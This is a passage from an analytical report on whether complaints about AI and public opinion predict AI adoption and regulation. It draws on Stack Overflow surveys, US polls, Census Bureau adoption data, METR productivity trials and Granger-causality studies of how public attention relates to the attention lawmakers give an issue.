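The respondents are also self-selected. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the survey over-represents people who visit the site often. Participation has dropped from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Many developers now take simple questions to an AI tool, and those who no longer visit Stack Overflow are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey could be losing some of the keenest AI users.

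A change in where respondents live could also change the overall results. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If Indian developers replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, measured trust would rise by more than three points even if no one changed their mind.

### Why trust seemed to jump from 31% to 87%

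ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives two figures for developers' trust in the accuracy of AI output in 2025, 29% and 33%. The 33% adds the 3.1% who said they "highly trust" it to the 29.6% who "somewhat trust" it. The 29% comes from Stack Overflow's summary, which announced a fall from 40%. It seems to count only "somewhat trust", which 40.3% chose in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. Counting both answers, trust fell from 43% to 33%.

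The 31% labeled "last year" on the 2026 results page is harder to explain. It matches the share of developers that Stack Overflow reported as distrusting AI in 2024. It also matches the 31.1% of developers with more than ten years' experience who trusted AI in 2025. Stack Overflow doesn't say where the number came from.

Stack Overflow worded the trust question the same way in 2024 and 2025. Its October 2026 retrospective attributes part of the 2025 change to a new neutral option, but the 2024 results already include "neither trust nor distrust", which 27% chose. The four answers listed for 2025 add up to 78%, so the remaining 22% presumably chose the neutral answer.

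In 2026 Stack Overflow dropped the word "accuracy" and replaced the scale with statements about when people trust AI output:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
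| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" to get 87%, and called this a huge increase from 31%. But a developer who checks every line of AI-written code could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their opinion or habits. Counting only people who trust AI for "many tasks" gives 23%, which would look like a fall from 33%. Neither comparison is valid. Non-users also gave almost none of the 2026 answers, but probably about a fifth of the 2025 answers.

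The new question may still be better for forecasting than the old one because it covers the conditions under which people rely on AI. Developers' reservations seem to reveal more about what they use AI for than about whether they use it at all. In 2025, 76% of those who answered a question about future plans did not intend to use AI for deployment and monitoring (releasing software and keeping it running), compared with 29% for writing code. In 2026, among developers who used AI in their work, 67% used it to generate code in familiar areas, 61% to debug code, and only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The 2025 and 2026 questions are not identical, but AI use was low for the same kind of work that developers had been reluctant to use it for.

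### Americans' views of AI

Polls of the general public can avoid the self-selection problem by recruiting people at random. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five such polls and excludes polls that anyone can sign up to answer. Roser warns about these opt-in polls by citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

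The table below combines some of Roser's figures with results from three other reports. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) covers ABC's poll with The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, and its summary gives no sample size.

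| Poll, 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52% | 37% | More excited: 9% |
| Navigator, October | Not given | More anxious than hopeful: 40% | 26% | More hopeful: 27% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm than good: 55% | – | More good: 34% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Bad for society: 57% | – | Good for society: 42% |
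| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 | Developing too quickly: 64% | About right: 25% | Too slowly: 8% |

Gallup, which surveyed 3,270 adults in May with Bentley University, also offered a middle answer and, like Pew, found only 9% positive.

Offering a middle answer seems to reduce the positive share far more than the negative one. Pew's poll, which offered one, found 52% negative and 9% positive, while the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, which reported no middle category, found 57% negative and 42% positive. Many people who lean mildly toward AI apparently choose the middle when it's offered. But the middle option can't explain the whole difference. Navigator offered one too and found that 27% were more hopeful, three times Pew's share for "excited", perhaps because it's easier to be hopeful about AI than excited. To isolate the option's effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the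 same question and include the middle answer for only one half.

Wording matters just as much for extreme risks. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll a month later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These answers don't conflict, because a person can reasonably be concerned about extinction while thinking it unlikely. But a forecaster who treated the two results as a trend would wrongly conclude that public fear had collapsed within weeks.

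Repeating the same question is safer. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. In 2021 Pew introduced the question by defining AI and mentioning "computer programs". It later changed this introduction slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift. Attitudes worsened while chatbots became common. Quinnipiac titled its March release "Americans' AI use increases while views on it sour".

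People may judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In the ABC News poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can still worry about what it will do to other people's jobs. The personal question seems more relevant to adoption and the social one to regulation, although the poll didn't test whether answers to either question predict those outcomes. Young adults show a similar split. 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older, yet young adults lead in AI adoption, according to the title of an earlier AP-NORC report.

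The strongest feelings are mostly negative. In the same poll, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. This imbalance may matter more for backlash than the overall majority does, since organizing a protest or boycott takes a few committed people, and people who only mildly disapprove rarely take part.

### How much people care

Legislators need to know whether voters who dislike AI care enough to act on it. In 2026, the share of Americans who see AI as a priority rose much faster than the share who disapprove of it. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share including AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue Navigator tested grew as much over the year. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, even the last five-point rise is unlikely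 to be due to chance alone.

By October, AI was about level with crime and taxes, but many more people picked inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) or health care (41%). Because respondents picked five issues, someone who ranks AI fifth counts the same as someone who ranks it first, so 21% is an upper limit on the share who put it first. Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, which Peters and Hogwood used, is a much stricter test. Picking AI as a top-five issue also doesn't mean that it will decide a person's vote.

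An issue can decide votes only if people also see a difference between the parties on it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. So shortly before the midterm elections, many voters had no clear reason to choose a party based on AI. That could change quickly if either party took a distinctive position, especially since 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans already thought AI was developing too fast.

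Rising salience could be a useful signal for regulation, because it changes over months while general disapproval is nearly always present. But Navigator's four readings are far too few to estimate a lead time or count false alarms. It's also unclear whether public concern was driving political activity or following it. In September, while the figure was climbing, President Trump met AI executives at the White House after technology leaders had publicly warned about AI. If people cared more because politicians were already talking about AI, the polls would partly be measuring political activity that a forecaster could have followed directly.

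### What support for regulation can predict

In an October Navigator Research poll, 66% of Americans said they wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. These results are some evidence of the direction in which public opinion would push lawmakers, but very little evidence of when lawmakers will act.

Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more regulation, so most states probably have a majority in favor. If all 50 do, that majority exists in every state that enacts a restriction and in every state that enacts nothing. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the forecast for each state stays at the base rate. Likewise, if a majority wants more regulation every month, its existence can't help predict the month in which a law will pass.

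Wanting AI regulated is also different from supporting a particular bill. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but Democrats and Republicans differed over how much priority to give environmental harm and competition with other countries. People also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Navigator let respondents choose up to three bodies they would trust with the job, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% the AI companies themselves. Legislators have to settle these questions when they write a bill, and each decision could lose the bill some supporters.

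Support for regulation is an even worse guide to adoption. Frequent users of AI were much more optimistic than people who seldom or never used it, with 40% more hopeful than anxious and 26% more anxious, compared with 11% and 58%. But 62% of frequent users still wanted more regulation, only four points below the public as a whole, and so did 57% of people who said they love the technology.

Frequent users are more hopeful about AI than everyone else, but use could still grow as anxiety spreads. Stack Overflow found a similar gap in 2026, when 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents. These figures compare different people at one moment, so they may mean that enthusiasts choose to use AI more, or that using it makes people like it. When a tool spreads beyond its first enthusiasts to people whose employers or classmates expect them to use it, average enthusiasm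 among users can fall while their number grows.

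## Whether complaints are followed by lower use

The second half of 2025 is the best available test of whether skepticism predicts lower use, because complaints about AI surged and several surveys recorded what companies and workers did next. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many users were disappointed. Later that month, a widely reported MIT study put the share of organizations getting no return from generative AI at 95%. In September, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of US Census Bureau data titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. Anyone who took these as warnings would have expected fewer companies to use AI a year later.

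### The 95% report

The MIT report was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They counted a project as a success only if it got past the pilot stage and showed measurable results, and they assessed returns about six months after the pilot. Critics objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative, that six months is a short time to earn back an investment, and that the report recommended the kind of agents NANDA works on.

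The headline number is also easy to misread. According to the report, 60% of organizations had evaluated specialized AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into production, so one in four of those that ran a pilot reached production. About 40% reported deploying general-purpose chatbots. Although the report became the best-known evidence of AI's failure, it also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription.

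A much larger survey also suggests that returns are hard to see. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about their own firms. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Yet 69% of the firms were using it, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The complaint about returns was largely accurate but a poor indicator of whether firms used AI, probably because they were acting on the gains they expected later.

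### What happened to use

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the share of companies with at least 250 employees answering yes peaked at about 14% in July 2025 and fell to about 12% by August.

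The dip was probably more than noise. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, of which 2.2% came from companies that large. That is about 440 companies, which gives a margin of error of about three points for a single round and a little over one point for the six-round averages in the chart. The true margins are somewhat wider because the survey weights its responses.

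But Allen finds that growth in AI use across all firms slowed in the second quarter of 2025, before GPT-5 and the MIT report came out, so the timing doesn't fit an early warning. Even with the slowdown, the share of firms using AI rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, over the year to September 2025, from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in "any business function". The reported share jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The old series ended, so it is uncertain whether large companies' use recovered by the old measure. Later readings, which all use the new question, show clear growth.

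The table combines figures from Allen and Willison with Census data charted in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied. The figures for workers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals rather than firms.

| Group and measure | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| All firms, producing goods or services | 5.7% (September 2024) | 9.6% (September 2025) |
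| All firms, any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Firms with 250+ employees, any business function (six-round average) | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 31% (November 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that complaints predicted a slowdown. Between August and November 2025, during the GPT-5 backlash and the 95% headlines, AI use at work grew faster than in any earlier quarter since the survey of workers began asking about AI in August 2024.

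Growth in AI use did stall for a while among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports no significant change in their use between December 2025 and May 2026, while use rose among larger firms. By October, though, Willison's averages for the smaller firms were between 21% and 23%. Most American firms are small, so the share of firms using AI mostly reflects use at small firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when weighted by number of employees.

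Spending records show the same trend as the surveys. Ramp, a company that handles corporate payments, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the share of adopters at 55.9% in September 2026, in an index covering more than 85,000 businesses. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes a steady rise since the jump that followed ChatGPT's launch. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and the index misses free tools and AI features built into other software, so its level is a poor estimate of adoption across the whole economy. Its trend is more informative, because payment records don't depend on the wording of survey questions.

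The skeptical wave of 2025 was therefore a false alarm for adoption. It was the second in the Census series, since use nearly doubled after the small drop that The Economist cited in 2024. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often such warnings fail. These totals also can't rule out that the complaints slowed the growth in use.

Firms' own plans were a better guide to AI use than public opinion. The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI within six months. At the start of 2025 about 9% did, and by the end of June actual use was about the same. Around the turn of the year, firms' answers implied 22% within six months, and use had reached 19.8% by early May. In the readings from December to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI six months later, and by early October 24.6% were. Those forecasts were within about two or three points of actual use,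 while a forecaster relying on public opinion would have got the direction wrong.

It will be harder to test whether lower use follows the next wave of skepticism, because the Census Bureau's survey question has changed again. Following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" on October 19, 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9% of businesses now don't know whether they use it. The share was about 10% or 11% in late 2025. No one has established that the new name caused the increase, but if it did, measured adoption could fall even if businesses use AI as much as before.

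### Complaints and use by the same people

National totals can't show whether the people who complain are the ones who stop using AI. A survey at Middlebury College in Vermont comes closer because it recorded both opinions and use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) analyzes responses from 634 students surveyed between December 2024 and February 2025. Just under half of them answered an optional question about what had led them to use AI in their academic work or made them hesitate. The researchers scored the tone of each answer with VADER, a word-list tool, grouped students with similar scores, and compared the groups' use.

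In the groups with negative scores, 83% to 92% of students had used generative AI at some point, and 69% to 85% were using it that semester. In the groups with positive scores, nearly everyone had tried it, and 87% to 100% were using it that semester. Students who wrote negatively about AI were therefore somewhat less likely to be using it, but anyone who assumed that such a student wasn't using it would have been wrong at least two times out of three.

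The link may be stronger than it looks, since a word list misclassifies many comments and such errors usually weaken a correlation. But the survey can't show that negative feelings came first, because it measured opinions and use at the same time. A student who had already decided against AI would naturally explain that decision in negative terms. Following the same students for another year would show whether the unhappy users stopped using AI.

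Surveys of other groups also find people using tools they doubt. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025, overlapping with the skeptical wave. Unreliable output was among the main complaints, but 80% used generative AI regularly. The rest mostly gave other reasons for not using it, such as lacking time or skill or seeing no need, although some thought the tools were too immature. The sample was small and not random. In a June 2025 Census survey of households, described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 35% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI to find information, but only 14% of people trusted that information.

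People may misreport their own AI use, so records of their work are a useful check. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-written code in what about 200,000 developers had posted on GitHub. They started with Python functions written by people, many of them from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote new code from the description. They then trained a classifier on these closely matched human and AI examples. Given a human function and an AI function it hadn't seen, the classifier would rank the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

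By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30% of the Python functions contributed by American developers, up from almost none in 2020. The share jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and the most experienced developers, who used it least, for 28%. The data end before the 2025 wave and cover only open-source Python, so they can't show how developers reacted to GPT-5. But they suggest that the release of a better tool predicts coders' use of AI better than their mood does.

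### Whether practitioners can tell how well the tools work

Practitioners' complaints would be more useful if their impressions of a tool matched its performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomized trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on large projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

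So these developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. That weakens the case for treating practitioners' complaints as an early warning of falling use, because people who don't notice a slowdown won't complain about it. It also helps explain why most of the developers kept using Cursor, the main tool in the trial, after it ended. The trial was small, though, and its participants worked on code they already knew unusually well, where an assistant can help least. They could also judge some things better than speed, such as whether the code was correct or the work was less tiring.

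METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both margins of error included zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The estimates probably understate the speedup, because the missing tasks were likely those where AI helped most.

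METR's experiment ran through the autumn of 2025, when the public was skeptical of AI. METR paid developers by the hour, but many turned down work rather than risk having to do it without AI. These refusals may be better evidence about adoption than the speed estimates.

### Why people complain and keep using AI

One reason people keep using technology they dislike is that their employers require it. Physicians who disliked their electronic record systems but kept using them were in much the same position. Some Middlebury students described similar pressure without a rule, saying they took up AI because their classmates were using it and they feared falling behind. Rules against AI may also affect use more than dislike of it does. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how they would respond to different policies, 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if it were unrestricted and 13.3%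 if it were banned. These are only stated intentions, but the gap is much wider than the one between students who made negative comments and those who made positive ones.

Another reason is that people learn which tasks not to use AI for. Among the Middlebury students who used it, 85% had it explain concepts and only 25% had it write essays. Someone who tries AI for essays, hates the result and goes back to asking it about chemistry has a complaint but still counts as a user in nearly every adoption series. This disappointment should appear in measures of how much people use AI and for what, but those measures are less common, and the levels they record can be low. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

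Heavy users also run into more faults. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one task out of 50. A developer who gives it 10 tasks a week will see such a mistake about every five weeks, while one who gives it 100 will see about two a week. If developers post complaints about a constant fraction of the mistakes they see, a tenfold rise in use produces ten times as many complaints. Even if a new version makes half as many mistakes per task, there will be five times as many complaints. A rise in complaints can therefore be a sign of growing adoption.

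Finally, the models keep improving, so complaints go out of date. The developers in METR's first trial used models from early 2025, and better ones were available by the time most people read about the results. A complaint might predict that a user will leave if the product doesn't change, but AI products usually change.

No study has measured how much each of these reasons matters. If mandates explain most of the gap between complaints and use, use could fall quickly at companies that drop their mandates. If the main reason is that people choose the right tasks for AI, there is no hidden dissatisfaction that could later lower use.

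### The European Commission's Twitter experiment

In 2021 the European Commission published a trial of using social media to track the adoption of new technology. Surveys are slow and expensive, and patents miss innovations that companies never patent. Markianidou and Izsak (2021), in *Capturing technology adoption via Twitter*, collected tweets from the year to April 2021 about AI and green technology in the car and chemical industries. They estimated uptake partly from the share of companies' Twitter activity about technology that concerned AI, and also measured the tone of public discussion.

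Chemical companies mentioned AI too rarely to provide a usable indicator. The sample included 1,215 firms from the European Union and 100 each from the Netherlands and the US, but each group produced fewer than 150 mentions in the year. Car companies mentioned AI more, but Tesla accounted for most of the American results. Tweets about AI are also a poor measure of its use, because firms can adopt AI without announcing it or advertise projects they never complete.

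The sentiment results depended on whose tweets were included. For AI and electric-vehicle technology in the EU, 8% of tweets were positive and 11% negative, but among accounts with many followers, 9% were positive and 7% negative. Markianidou and Izsak called the sentiment inconclusive, partly because many of the technologies were still immature. They thought Twitter could complement other sources but advised against using it for policy statistics, because the companies that tweet aren't representative and no one could validate the results.

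The project never compared its indicators with actual adoption figures, so it shows how hard such a measure is to build but not whether it would work.

### OpenAI's flat revenue

A possible exception to the pattern of rising use appeared in late 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Any stall would be very recent, because third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, The Next Web, 2026).

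No one seems to have forecast the reported stall in OpenAI's revenue from posts or surveys. Reddit posts about OpenAI's models had been growing more negative since late 2022, which in hindsight was a possible signal. However, anyone who bet on falling revenue during that time would have lost money for three years. Payment data were a more direct warning sign. In Ramp's index, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose through most of 2025 and then leveled off, about a year before the reported stall.

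Sentiment might help to predict which AI company will gain customers, even if it can't predict whether people will use less AI. While Reddit users became more negative about OpenAI, they became more positive about Anthropic, and in 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the provider with the most paying customers among businesses in Ramp's index. This fits Hirschman's account of exit, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another AI model fairly easily. But two companies are very little evidence, and a better product could explain both the friendlier posts and the new customers.

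## Whether online attention moves before lawmakers do

Complaints about AI did not predict lower use in 2025, but they could still predict regulation. A legislator may respond to people who dislike AI even if they keep using it. Complaints can forecast regulation only if public attention to an issue rises before lawmakers' attention does, and lawmakers' attention then leads to binding rules. Researchers have tested the first condition fairly well, though mostly on issues other than AI. There is much less evidence on the second.

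### How lead-lag tests work

Suppose a researcher knows what share of the public's posts, and of lawmakers' posts, concerned AI each week. If the two shares rise and fall together, they are correlated, but a correlation doesn't reveal which moves first. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for that. The researcher forecasts lawmakers' attention from its own past values, then adds past values of public attention. If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, public attention "Granger-causes" lawmakers' attention. With one week of history, the second forecast is

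lawmakers' attention this week = a + b × lawmakers' attention last week + c × public attention last week + error

The first forecast leaves out the term with c. Adding a term always shrinks the errors on the data used to fit the equation, so the test asks whether they shrink enough:

F = (reduction in squared error / number of added terms) / (remaining squared error / (observations − coefficients))

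Suppose there are 20 observations, and the squared errors add up to 120 without public attention and 90 with it. The equation has three coefficients (a, b and c), so F = (30 / 1) / (90 / 17), or about 5.7. If public attention had no predictive value, F would exceed 4.45 only 5% of the time, so most researchers would call this result significant. They would then swap the two series and repeat the test, because each may help to predict the other.

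A vector autoregression, or VAR, does the same for several series at once. It has one equation for each series, and each equation includes the past values of all of them. Researchers usually present the results as impulse responses, which are the changes the equations predict in the other series over the following days after one series rises by a set amount. *Shifting Narratives* (2025), which examines news coverage of homelessness, uses Granger tests for pairs of series and a VAR for several together.

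Neither method can rule out a common cause. If a chatbot leaks private conversations on Monday, users might post about it that day, while senators' staff take until Wednesday to prepare statements. The posts would then help predict the statements even if no senator had read them, but they would add little for a forecaster who already knew about the leak. The order of events can also mislead when people post about something they expect, such as a vote scheduled for next week, because their posts come before the vote without causing it.

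King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, recruited 48 mostly small news outlets and randomly assigned the dates on which groups of them published stories on agreed subjects. The stories produced 13,166 extra posts in the broad policy areas they covered over the week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. Because the dates were random, outside events can't easily explain the increase, so the experiment is good evidence that news coverage causes online discussion. A surge of posts may therefore partly reflect earlier news coverage. Researchers can't randomly assign public anger, so studies of whether Congress responds to it have to rely on weaker, non-experimental methods.

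### Who moved first in Congress

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019), the most detailed study of the US Congress, uses a vector autoregression (VAR) and draws on about 650,000 tweets that members of the 113th Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on monthly polls, which are too infrequent to show who moved first when attention shifts within days.

For comparison, they collected tweets from a random sample of about 25,000 American users and from 10,000 "attentive" users who followed at least one of five major news outlets. They also sampled 10,000 supporters of each party, defined as people who followed at least three members of Congress from that party and none from the other. They used tweets from 36 large news organizations to measure media attention.

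A topic model, a program that finds words that tend to appear together, sorted the members' tweets into 100 topics. Many, such as Valentine's Day, had nothing to do with policy. The researchers identified 53 political topics and merged those that covered the same issue in different words, leaving 46 issues. For example, Democrats and Republicans described the 2013 government shutdown so differently that the program treated it as separate topics. Without the merger, each party could have seemed more responsive to its own supporters than it was.

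They then measured what share of each group's daily discussion went to each issue. In their VAR, a group's attention on a given day depends on every group's attention over the previous seven days. The table shows how many percentage points members' cumulative attention to an issue is estimated to rise over 15 days after another group's attention to it rises from zero to 10%.

| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress, after a one-day rise | Democrats in Congress, after a lasting rise | Republicans in Congress, after a one-day rise | Republicans in Congress, after a lasting rise |
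|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | 3 | 7 | about 3 | about 7 |
| The other party's supporters | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| General public | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Members of Congress followed the public more than they led it. When one party's members increased their attention to an issue by 10 points in a day, the attention of Republican supporters grew by only about 0.75 points if those members were Democrats and 1.25 if they were Republicans. These estimates compare rises of equal size, but large rises are more likely in Congress, whose members talk about politics far more than other people do. Barberá and colleagues consider a 10-point rise among the general public unlikely.

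A forecaster therefore needs to know who is posting as well as how many people are. A surge among a party's supporters predicts more attention from that party's lawmakers than an equal surge among the general public does. The study has no separate sample of developers or other practitioners, and none of its 46 issues is AI (the closest is probably the National Security Agency surveillance scandal). It is also hard to say which party's supporters a forecaster should watch, because neither party is clearly more trusted on AI in 2026.

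News coverage had a stronger lead. Shifts in media attention predicted later shifts in every other group's attention better than the reverse. The model includes the media's tweets, so the public's lead over Congress isn't simply a result of both reacting to those outlets. But other common causes remain possible, as Barberá and colleagues acknowledge.

The study can't easily be used to find false alarms either, meaning surges in public attention that Congress ignored. Its 46 issues come from what members of Congress tweeted about, so an issue that angered the public but that Congress never mentioned would be missing. The researchers got similar results when they drew topics from everyone's tweets, which supports their estimate of the average response, but they don't report how often false alarms occurred.

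Most importantly, the study measures how much attention lawmakers give an issue in their tweets, not their stance on it or the laws they pass. At best, it supports a forecast that members of Congress will soon talk more about an issue.

### Parties in Switzerland and op-eds in Sweden

In Switzerland, the same method showed less clearly who moved first. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) compared 2.78 million newspaper articles with about 6,500 tweets by parties and 210,000 by politicians from 2018 and 2019. The four issues studied were the environment, gender equality, Europe and immigration. Newspapers, parties and politicians all influenced one another, but in general none led the others more than it followed them.

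The exception was the environment, where newspapers followed parties' tweets more than parties followed newspapers, by just over two percentage points. This difference may be real, but it could also be due to chance, because the researchers made 12 comparisons (three pairs of groups on four issues). Even if no group led another on any issue, and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

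The large climate strikes of 2019, which the model does not account for, may also have prompted both the parties' tweets and the newspaper coverage. If parties reacted to the strikes faster than newspapers did, a forecaster would have learned more from the protesters' plans than from the parties' tweets.

The Swiss study doesn't include posts by the general public, so it can't test whether politicians follow public complaints. Gilardi and colleagues distinguish a "symbolic" agenda, such as tweets and parliamentary questions, from a "substantial" agenda of actual decisions, and they expect media coverage to influence the symbolic agenda more. If they are right, studies of tweets will tend to overstate how much government decisions respond to attention.

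In the Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. The number rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the study did not test whether the rise came before or after lawmakers took up the subject.

Academics wrote 31 of the pieces, people in industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organizations 10. People from industry and academia co-wrote the other four. Risk was a central argument in 22 of the academics' pieces but only three of the politicians'. Computer scientists wrote mostly about near-term risks such as biased training data, and none of their pieces focused on long-term or existential risk.

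Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians are leading the debate. Their evidence shows that academics wrote more of the articles, but not that they moved first. To test that, they would need to compare the dates of academics' warnings with the dates of politicians' statements or decisions. Even a clear order in the newspapers could be misleading, because the main binding rules for Sweden came from the European Union. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT and the surge in Swedish op-eds, and some of the op-eds were responses to the proposal.

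### News coverage and federal laws

Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018) tried to predict laws from news coverage. In *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, they argued that framing, the way news presents a subject, is a "causal precursor" to federal legislation. For each subject, they counted the articles published each year in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* and measured how similar the articles were. They called periods when both measures were high "prenatal periods" and reported that these foreshadowed about 42% of federal laws in the years they studied.

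That figure covers only cases in which a law followed. If prenatal periods also covered 42% of the years in which no law followed, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and if they covered only 14%, it would be 3. The paper doesn't report the actual share.

Sheshadri and colleagues report a median F of 5.63 for their Granger tests, against a threshold of 4.45. That threshold fits a test with one year of history and about 20 yearly observations, as in the worked example. If news had no predictive value, an F at least as large as the median would then occur about 3% of the time. This is modest evidence, and with so few observations, one or two unusual years can easily decide the result.

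*Framing Matters* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018), a companion paper, tests predictions of whether each year would bring significant legislative activity on a subject. It reports 13 correct predictions out of 14 for surveillance and five out of seven for HTML5, a standard for building web pages. But predicting no surveillance activity every year would have been right about 11 times out of 14, since nearly all the activity the paper describes fell between 2013 and 2015. The researchers also counted debates as legislative activity, and for cyberbullying they used state laws because there was no federal one.

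The published version, *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news* (Sheshadri and Singh, 2019), claims more cautiously that news "appears to influence" legislation. The evidence comes from eight cases, seven American and one British. Sheshadri and Singh chose subjects where a law had passed and their data suggested a period of concentrated news, so the sample excludes any cases where news was concentrated but no law passed.

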